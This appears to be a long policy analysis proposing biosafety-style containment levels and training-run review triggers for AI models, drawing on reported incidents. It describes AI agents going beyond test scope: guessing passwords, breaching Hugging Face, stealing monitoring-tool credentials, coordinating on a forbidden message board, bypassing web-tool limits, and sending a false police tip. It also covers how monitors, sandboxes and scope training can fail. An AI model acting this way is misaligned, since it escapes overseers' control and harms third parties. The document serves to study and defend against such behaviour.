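Irregular had the same problem with other customers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August, Meta confirmed one the same week, and Google followed in September. Willison (2026) notes that in the Google case, Gemini guessed passwords to enter one system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others.

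Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do. Constantin is right about how the models got online. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests. The CDC's anthrax accident was similar because everyone downstream trusted a safety step that had not worked.

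But the configuration does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept going. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both and admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Irregular found the attacks hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even without them, so an ordinary alarm would go off constantly. A useful monitor must be given the test's targets so that it can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

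The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another laboratory. In one, Sol used an access token that another agent had left in public view. AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

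Models can also act in unintended ways during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

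Anthropic found minimal real-world effects and rated these cases as much less severe than those from the summer. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. A false tip to the police requires no hacking skill, so containing only the models that are good at hacking would not have prevented it.

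### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and soon locked away the research model's weights. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response.

The containment measures resemble those of a high-level biology laboratory. OpenAI now requires risky code to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the physical one. Two sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and another around the wider cluster, and a compromised run should not be able to change either. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that runs can still reach. It also regularly uses its own models to attack these defences, since a change that looks harmless can open a gap.

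OpenAI uses other models to check an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is still building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers. It says the current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

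That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the recipient had again let the run continue. The rule that staff should pause when in doubt addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than any new detector would. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

### A draft of containment levels for models

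These repairs, together with the rules Anthropic now sets for outside testers, cover most of what a graded system would need. Anthropic asks testers to keep cyber evaluations off the internet by default, check the configuration before each evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the tasks are solvable. The instructions must state what the model may attack, and a live monitor must be able to end the run. Levels modelled on biosafety could combine these rules as follows.

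| Level | What runs there | Network and tools | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model with its normal safeguards, doing ordinary work | Sandbox; it may read websites but needs approval to submit or publish anything | Automated review of its actions |
| 2 | A model with its normal safeguards, doing offensive tasks | No internet; all targets inside the sandbox | Written scope; staff test the seal and confirm that tasks are solvable |
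| 3 | An attack model, or a capable general model without its usual safeguards, on any task | Virtual machine; two independent network barriers; no server or login shared between runs | Live monitor that can end a run; any unexplained alert stops the whole test |
| 4 | A Level 3 model that can find zero-days or has escaped a sandbox | Separate machines with no route to another network; staff copy tools in and inspect results before they leave | Two people start the test; somebody outside the team approves any restart |

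The containment level depends on the run as well as the model, just as laboratories may test for a virus at BSL-2 but must grow it at BSL-3. Sol would be at Level 1 when it edits a document with its safeguards on, and at Level 3 or 4 when it is tested on ExploitGym without them.

Level 4 would have removed the package server from the Hugging Face case, because staff would have copied the software in beforehand. Level 3 would have ruled out the shared server and login that let one agent's discovery reach the rest, and its stopping rule would have ended the test on 27 June. It is less certain that Level 3's network barriers would have held, because the agents took control of the machine that hosted their sandbox and found new flaws in software that OpenAI had just repaired.

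The events of May are a harder test for the scheme. The first attempt to get out came from an agent working on a spreadsheet, and a laboratory that chose levels by task would have put that run at Level 1. Level 3 therefore has to cover any capable model without its safeguards, whatever its task, including during training. This would be expensive, because training involves an enormous number of runs.

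The Irregular tests were already designed for a closed network, so a higher level would have helped only if someone had checked that the network was closed. Biologists inspect and certify a BSL-3 laboratory before using it, and again at intervals. Irregular would need to check more often, because one changed setting can open a network and someone may register a domain that matches a fictional name. AISI could not have run its test as designed at Level 2 or above. The limits at Level 1 would have stopped the false police tip, but probably not every case in Anthropic's October report.

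Many of the newest models would belong at Level 4, including GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which have both found zero-days. Yet OpenAI sells access to both, and a model cannot serve customers from machines with no outside connection. Such levels can therefore cover only training and testing. After release, protection depends on who may use the model and what the company monitors.

### Where the comparison fails

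Because a virus does not look for a way out, it escapes only when a person makes a mistake or equipment fails. Biologists can therefore treat the failures of separate barriers as mostly unrelated and multiply their probabilities. An AI agent that has broken through one barrier may have the skill to break through the next. After OpenAI closed the agents' route through the package server, the agents were back online within two days. They also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, whereas a pathogen cannot tamper with a laboratory's alarm.

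We therefore cannot multiply the three one-in-a-hundred chances of failure to get one in a million. A second barrier helps most when whatever defeats the first would not also defeat the second. For example, disconnecting the network cable protects against a flaw that two filters built on the same software might share.

Running another copy of a model takes little more than computing time, whereas a biology laboratory can limit how much virus it grows and how many people handle it. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within two or three days. At that scale, a one-in-10,000 event is worth planning for. If copies find somewhere to leave messages for one another, many can quickly repeat what one has managed to do.

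An attack model can be easier to stop than a pathogen. The research model's weights stayed on OpenAI's machines while it attacked Hugging Face, so the company could end the attack by shutting the model down, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has infected a farm. This advantage would disappear if an agent or a thief copied the weights elsewhere, and shutting a model down does not recover stolen data.

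Biologists can study a virus in a sealed cabinet without making the results less accurate, but a sealed test may underestimate what a hacking model can do, because real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up their targets. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is therefore sometimes critical, and AISI also chose to allow it. After the summer's incidents, Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI laboratories and security firms were reconsidering internet access during tests.

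In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly similar rules on internet access. Anthropic allows no internet access by default but will consider exceptions when it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. OpenAI lets high-risk runs use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific task requires it. Such a service still needs close control. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, using credentials that others had accidentally made public.

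A better default would be to copy the tools and reference pages a task needs into the sandbox beforehand. The test would lose some realism, but testers could estimate how much by giving a less capable model the same tasks with and without internet access. Live access would then need a specific reason, such as testing how a model researches its target.

### Training a model to stay within scope

Unlike a virus, an attack model can be trained to leave certain systems alone. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to do this after the Hugging Face incident. In OpenAI's honeypot test, which placed easy targets outside the model's permitted scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%.

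Over 100,000 runs, the older model would commit about 5,510 violations and the newer model about 70, a roughly 79-fold improvement. If the runs were independent, a laboratory would have a better than even chance of at least one violation after 13 runs of the older model or 990 of the newer one. But a company that tests models in bulk could exceed 990 runs in an afternoon.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review, or about four in 100,000, were enough for real break-ins at three organisations. That rate is well below GPT-6 Cyber's on the honeypot, but the two measure different things, since OpenAI surrounded its model with easy targets and most of Anthropic's runs contained none. A rate of 70 would be far too high if every violation reached a real system.

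Safety instructions brought GPT-6 Cyber's rate down to zero, and they also made a large difference to the models in the Hugging Face case. When OpenAI later tested how readily those models attacked systems outside their task, the software and instructions from its products cut the rate by more than a factor of 100 in early experiments. Instructions are easy to add, and a laboratory that leaves them out to measure a model's full ability gives up a useful barrier. It could keep the instructions about scope and remove only those that discourage hacking itself.

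A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. An easy target beside a difficult task is a familiar kind of trap, and models trained after the Hugging Face incident became public could have been trained on accounts of it. In an update to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on models' awareness of tests.

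Other tests of Astra had mixed results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that on one OpenAI measure, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But outside evaluators saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

It is just as dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it was on the real internet. Training a model on many artificial traps might even encourage this belief, unless the model learns to respect its limits whether or not it thinks its surroundings are real. Scope training also depends on accurate instructions. In the Irregular tests, the model had a false description of its network and no clear limit on where it could search. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access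 the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. That instruction still holds if the network is misconfigured.

Anthropic has evidence that the habit of breaking limits can start in training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than the company's public models did. Removing impossible or easily cheated exercises may therefore help as much as adding lessons about scope. This work is slow, and when Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems.

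Scope training is worth having at every level, but a laboratory should not be allowed to move a model to a lower level because of it. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once in 100,000 runs, a laboratory would need about 300,000 independent runs with no violations. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

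## Which training runs should need a special review?

AI laboratories train models all the time, and many runs are small experiments that no committee needs to see. A review system therefore needs a trigger, a test that picks out the runs that must wait for approval. The trigger could be based on the developer's intent, a list of covered models or training methods, a measured level of capability, or an outcome that somebody could reasonably expect from the run.

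Reviewers can apply some of these triggers before training starts. They can ask about intent, consult a list, or consider the expected outcome, though that forecast may be wrong. They can't measure a model until it exists, and by then the dangerous version may already be on the company's servers.

### Lists and forecasts in biology

The list of agents in the 2012 policy on dual use research left out mousepox, although the vaccine-resistant mousepox virus of 2001 had helped start the debate. It also left out horsepox. In 2018, Canadian researchers described assembling the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a company, a method that might also work for smallpox. The list included smallpox, but a scientist could learn a good deal about recreating or strengthening it from experiments on its relatives.

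The 2017 framework relied on officials to predict whether a project would create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. They seldom predicted that one would, and the special panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed only a handful of projects over the next several years.

Such forecasts can be wrong. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, to build hybrids of bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan. NIH decided that the funding pause then in force did not cover the work, but it required the researchers to stop and report any hybrid that grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. One hybrid later made mice unexpectedly sicker than its parent did. NIH complained in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Although the forecast had failed, the numerical limit at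 least gave officials a specific rule to enforce.

Experts also disagree about whether a given experiment made a virus more dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original covid virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while the original virus killed 100% and Omicron killed none. The university said its researchers had made the original virus less dangerous. Critics said the researchers had made Omicron more dangerous. The two sides agreed on the numbers, but the policy did not specify which of the two viruses to use as the baseline.

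Specialists also disagreed about bird flu, even after long deliberation. In 2012 the US government's biosecurity advisory board voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing a revised paper on a virus that had become able to spread between ferrets. The vote was about publication, which is a different question from whether to allow an experiment.

### What the developer intended

A trigger based on intent would have missed the mousepox experiment, because the scientists wanted a contraceptive for mice. This trigger works better for models that a laboratory openly builds for offensive work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also catches a change that a capability test can miss. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI rates this model High, the same as its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability threshold would therefore treat the two models alike,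 although GPT-5.6-Cyber carries out nearly all the advanced offensive requests that Sol refuses.

A developer's intent in training a model is a poor guide to the model's hacking skill. When Irregular compared OpenAI's newer models on 288 hacking challenges, GPT-6 Cyber, which was trained for hacking, solved 90, and GPT-6 Astra, a general model, solved 96. The gap is too small to mean much, and GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks. But a rule that covered only models trained for hacking would have required a review of GPT-6 Cyber and not of GPT-6 Astra, which was about as good.

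This trigger fails worse on OpenAI's unreleased internal research model, which did most of the damage in the Hugging Face intrusion. The model had been trained for persistence and teamwork, which are useful in any agent that has to finish a long project, so a developer could honestly report that the run had no offensive purpose.

Both traits helped the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the forbidden message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Working together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

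A training run should need special review if it is meant to increase a model's offensive skill or reduce its refusals, whatever the developer's reasons. If good intentions were enough for an exemption, OpenAI's cyber models could avoid review, since the company presents them as tools for defence.

### A list of models or methods

A government can name the models it is worried about, but the list goes out of date with the next release. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same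 flaws without a jailbreak, and a list of names can't settle that dispute.

Listing models by size is more durable. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But a size threshold is a poor way to find attack models, because a laboratory can make an existing model much more permissive with a short extra training run.

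A list of methods would suit training better. It might include reinforcement learning on exploit tasks, retraining that reduces refusals, and training on attacks against other models. Staff know which methods they are using, so they would find it harder to argue that a run fell outside the rule. But a list misses dangerous methods that nobody thought to include, the same weakness that let the mousepox experiment through. In early 2026, for example, few people would have thought to list training for persistence.

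### Capability thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. OpenAI sets the Critical threshold at either of the following:

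- in "many hardened real-world critical systems", the model can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human intervention
- told no more than the broad aim, the model can work out a new plan of attack against "hardened targets" and carry it through from start to finish

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, at least until early 2026. The company tested for cyber skills and decided case by case, and in April 2026 it chose to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

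OpenAI's definition is the easiest of the three to test, because it describes things a model can do. Google DeepMind's definition requires an estimate of how many attackers would use the model and what they could have done without it. That estimate is closer to what the public cares about, but two honest assessors could differ widely on it.

Even OpenAI's wording is open to dispute, as Astra's rating shows. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers to ExploitBench in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this set, and found and used two zero-days while being tested on it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox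 when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

Irregular tested Astra at about the same time and agreed that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against "fully hardened targets". Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a demanding benchmark that uses real phones, databases and networks with their defences on, in which nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The two assessments can both be right, because neither "hardened" nor "many" has a fixed meaning. OpenAI had strong evidence for one browser and one operating system, which is limited support for the word "many".

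A threshold of this kind also takes effect late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the precautions for developing models of Astra's class: stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of all activity, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before anyone in the company uses it. Some of this work began before the rating, when OpenAI paused part of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen isolation and monitoring. But the rating came only after training had produced the capability. It was better for OpenAI to act in August, when it could say only that Critical was possible, than to wait for proof. Testing saved copies during a run would give even earlier warning.

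The threshold also becomes less selective as the field advances. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical, including one in its cheaper Sol line. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber. If most new models are Critical, the rating can still be used to set minimum security, but a review body can no longer use it to choose which runs to review.

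The danger depends on a model's behavior as well as its skill. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in more than half of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so a review trigger based only on skill would wrongly rank it as the greater risk for this behavior.

### Does the skill belong to the model?

Riegler and colleagues raise a more basic objection to capability thresholds. They argue that offensive capability is a property of the model, the software around it and the test combined, so restricting a model addresses only part of the problem. The surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

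In their main hacking experiment, the researchers planted nine weaknesses in a program and had a very small language model, with 1.2 billion weights, look for them. The model's harness included pattern-matching rules, a handmade collection of exploits and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The full system found all nine weaknesses. Without the handmade parts, the same model found none when it had to produce a crash as proof and two when it only had to name the right line of code, so crediting the model itself with all nine would badly overrate it.

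They also had five copies of a model of this size attack two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 225 times each. The copies shared a memory of what had worked and combined or altered the best attacks over 15 rounds. An automated judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude as successes, but a person who read those replies found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge scored 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o as successes, while the person counted 45.8% as harmful. Only one person reviewed the replies, without recording each decision, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o much more vulnerable than Claude.

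The attackers improved by changing their prompts, without further training the model. A rule about training runs would not have applied to them, which supports the claim by Riegler and colleagues that whoever builds the harness should have to assess the whole system. Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a project in which a program searched for better harnesses. Using a model whose weights anyone can download, it found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten.

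AISI has since published a good test of this argument. Its Zero Energy range is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak route for the model to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that this one has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off and without human help.

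| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The medians come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

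Performance collapsed when Riegler and colleagues took away most of the harness but kept the same model. AISI changed the model on the same network, and the success rate rose from zero to 100%. So for the strongest models, the model itself matters a great deal. Constantin also reports that the Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the test, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can do this depends less on the person assembling the harness.

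According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more compute or different prompts. A configuration mistake gave all three models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details, so the test is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one. No security team was watching for intruders, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks.

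AISI's earlier work supports this. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it tested seven models on simulated attacks, giving them different computing budgets. Each tenfold increase in computing raised a model's score by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. A laboratory could therefore keep a model's score under a threshold by ending the test early.

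Riegler and colleagues are right that a capability score means little without its test conditions, but Zero Energy shows that a review trigger tied to the model is still useful. A review rule should fix those conditions in advance. The laboratory should test the model without safeguards, with good tools and a generous budget, and both as single agents and in groups. Testing one agent at a time would have underrated OpenAI's research model, whose copies achieved more together than alone.

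AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about novel attacks on hardened targets, but the results came three months after OpenAI had to decide.

### Forecasting what a run will produce

A trigger based on expected outcomes can apply before training starts and cover methods that nobody has listed. A reviewer would look at the starting model's test results, the tasks in the planned training and how much similar runs have improved earlier models. This evidence would have been enough to trigger a review for Astra, because OpenAI already rated Sol High and a more capable successor was likely to be a better hacker.

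Exact forecasts are much harder. AISI specialises in measuring these abilities, yet it expected Zero Energy to last much longer than one round of testing. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. Reviewers should therefore act on a modest chance of a dangerous result, because if they wait until they think it likely, they will often be too late.

The review criteria also need a baseline for comparison, or people will repeat the argument over the Boston University virus. Anthropic is developing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool could produce an equivalent result about as easily. The same comparison would keep a review body from spending weeks on a small model that adds nothing new. But the baseline rises with every public release, so a run that needed review in spring might not need it by autumn, even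 if it is just as dangerous. A fixed threshold should therefore also apply to the most capable models.

Applied to four cases, the triggers give these results. The last is a hypothetical small model that a laboratory trains to write jailbreaks.

| Training run | Intent | List | Measured capability | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes: more offensive skill, fewer refusals | Yes, if the list covers retraining to reduce refusals | At High, yes; at Critical, no | Yes: a capable model that will carry out attacks |
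| GPT-6 Astra | No: a general model | Only if the list covers large models | Yes, at Critical, but late | Yes: successor to a model already rated High |
| OpenAI's internal research model | No: persistence and teamwork | Only if the list covers large models or training agents to work together | Probably at High, judging by Sol, which is of similar size | Uncertain at the start; yes once it began probing for ways around its tasks |
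| Small model trained to attack chatbots | Yes | Yes, if the list covers attacks on other models | No: the cyber thresholds don't measure jailbreaking | Only if its attacks are likely to work on models that guard something dangerous |

Expected outcome is the best trigger for review, but it depends most on judgement, and reviewers in biology have often disagreed. The other triggers are useful where they leave less room for disagreement. A laboratory could automatically send to review any run that is meant to add offensive skill or reduce refusals, or that uses a listed method. For every other large run, the developers would write down beforehand what they expect the model to be able to do, and someone outside the team would check the forecast.

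The forecast should come with limits, like the tenfold growth limit that NIH set for the coronavirus hybrids. If a saved copy of the model reaches a capability threshold, or agents start looking for ways out of their environment, training should stop until reviewers have seen the evidence. OpenAI's staff noticed such probing become more common during one of the runs behind the research model. Such a limit would have sent the run to review then, whatever its developers had intended.

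## Who should do the reviewing?

Reviewers can work for the laboratory, for the government or for neither. In American biology, committees at research institutions do most of the reviewing, and federal panels look at a few of the most dangerous projects. AI companies mostly review their own training runs and bring in outsiders when they choose to.

### Institutional biosafety committees

In 1976 NIH published rules for experiments that combine genetic material from different sources and required the institutions it funded to set up institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) to oversee those experiments. Most IBCs also review other dangerous work, such as research on deadly pathogens, although *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that NIH policy does not require this. An IBC needs at least five members who together have the expertise to judge the research. Under the membership rule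 quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership*, at least two of them must have no affiliation with the institution. These unaffiliated members represent the people who live nearby.

The scientist in charge of a project makes the first risk assessment and proposes a containment level. The committee then checks the staff's training, the building, the protective equipment and the plan for spills, as *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* describes. It can demand changes or refuse approval. NIH officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they would not fund a proposal the local committee had rejected (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026). A small university committee can therefore block a federal grant, though its job is to judge whether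 the work is safe, not whether it is worth doing.

A committee at Main Line Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, recently used this power. Its *IBC 03 25 26 meeting minutes* (2026) record that members found protocols for enterovirus work too incomplete to assess and worried that they could not defend them in an outside audit. The committee refused to look at the protocols again until the investigator had made every revision it requested.

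Some biosafety committees used to do far less. In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a campaign group called the Sunshine Project, asked nearly 400 institutions for the minutes of their committees' last two meetings. He found that some committees had not been meeting and that others would not send usable minutes. In a press article that GMWatch (2005) reposted, the microbiologist Mark Wheelis said that committees would have to stop acting as "a rubber stamp" before they could take on biosecurity as well.

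Missing minutes don't prove that nobody reviewed the work. But in 2007 the Sunshine Project, an outside group with a right to see documents, also found through its records requests that Texas A&M University had not reported a worker's infection with Brucella, a select agent. The CDC then suspended the university's research on select agents.

NIH has since made such requests less necessary. Institutions must post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025, and NIH now publishes the committees' membership lists.

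More recent surveys suggest that the quality of local review depends heavily on money and staff. In a 2024 survey of biosafety professionals, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* found that for-profit institutions were less likely than public and non-profit ones to review experiments that the dual-use policy did not cover. Respondents also thought that larger biosafety teams were better at compliance and reporting. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), based partly on conversations with people in the field, found that biosafety staff often lack the authority to act decisively. These are practitioners' opinions, and they don't show how many accidents the committees prevent. The finding about for-profit institutions is still a warning for AI, because companies do most of the relevant training.

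An institution can also hire a company to run its IBC. Hospitals often do this for gene-therapy trials when they have little other research that needs an IBC. The company can supply experts whom a small hospital could not employ, but its income comes from the institutions whose work it reviews.

### Federal reviewers

A committee that is good at choosing gloves and safety cabinets may know little about how somebody could misuse a result. Under the 2014 policy on dual use research of concern, institutions that worked on the 15 listed agents needed a separate institutional review entity, but they could staff it partly or entirely with IBC members. The July 2026 policy keeps these entities and requires each to have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research they review. The policy only encourages institutions to include somebody from the local community,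 so the committee for the more dangerous work may have no outsiders.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which split over the bird flu paper in 2012, advises the government on policy and sometimes on a particular study, but does not approve experiments. In its review of the 2017 framework, NSABB (2023) found the extra federal review generally appropriate, but thought the framework gave investigators and institutions too small a part in identifying research that needed federal review. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an account of the board's draft findings by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, emphasises how few projects NIH sent for that review.

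*Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, gives the outcomes for the four projects that the HHS panel reviewed. Two were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and then fallen under the 2014 funding pause. The panel received them in 2018 and approved them with changes, and NIH's infectious disease institute released the money in 2019. The panel received the other two in 2019 and 2024 and rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in both. The institute funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

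The panel turned down two of the four cases it reviewed, so it did not simply approve everything, though four cases are too few to conclude much more. But NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents listed in the dual-use policies. Although most of them would not have met the framework's definition of an enhanced pandemic pathogen, the officials who decided what to refer had far more influence than the panel did. Even an excellent review board at an AI company could have far less influence than the research teams if they chose which runs it saw.

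The public also knew little about the panel. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS publish information about its reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. GAO found that agencies shared details of risk reviews with other parts of the government that they did not share with the public. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because they were not required to.

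The 2026 policy replaces the panel with a single board for the whole government, called the independent third-party review body. Its members are to be officials and experts in fields that include microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The board must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an urgent case. It must also publish an annual report.

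Calling the board "independent" overstates its independence, since the agencies that fund the research also set up the board, and officials may sit on it. The funding agency still makes the final decision. ASPR says a federally funded research and development centre will administer the board, which should make it more independent. Such centres are run by outside organisations under long-term government contracts, with rules against conflicts of interest. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have gone further by creating an independent agency with nine members appointed by the president. GAO describes two similar bills from 2025, under which a board would approve funding as well as review it.

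### What NIH's draft would change

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would require local committees to review work with all biohazards, not only genetic engineering. An institution that took any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its covered research, whoever paid for it.

Currently, a full committee must review every project that needs its approval. Under the new rules described by NIH (2026), one committee member or a small group could approve lower-risk work, such as research with well-understood cell lines. These reviewers could still refer a project to the full committee, according to CITI Program, which trains research staff. Some work with new or poorly understood pathogens would need approval from both the committee and NIH. Every approval would last at most three years.

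The draft would also give committees some independence from NIH. They now need its permission to lower the containment level for any project, but under the draft they could decide for themselves when the pathogen poses only a moderate risk. This partly meets a request from some microbiologists, reported in NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), for biosafety officers to have more power and for NIH to approve fewer experiments. In return, each institution would have to get NIH's approval for a written assurance of how it runs its biosafety programme, and renew the assurance at least every four years. Any institution with a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory would have to appoint a biosafety officer.

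The greatest change may be to accident reports. Institutions would have to post all of them online, including those too minor to send to NIH, along with any final response from NIH. NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) extends this rule to externally run committees, so that an institution could not hide an accident by hiring a company to run its committee. Institutions could also report near misses, voluntarily and confidentially, to a new national data centre. NIH would not punish them for what they reported unless a pathogen had escaped or infected somebody. People are more likely to admit a near miss on those terms, and near misses are much more common than accidents.

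### The AI companies' own reviewers

The three companies' 2025 safety policies gave the work to their own senior staff.

| Company | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Company leadership, which may reject the group's advice; a board committee oversees it |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive | The officer and the chief executive, who inform the board |
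| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, led by senior staff | These councils or another Google governance body, which approve a plan when a model nears a danger threshold |

OpenAI's group does see attack models, such as the retrained gpt-oss, but it only makes recommendations, so it can't stop a training run by itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee is further from the research and has more power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a release.

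The power to stop a release comes late for an attack model. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so a committee that could stop only releases would have had no chance to intervene.

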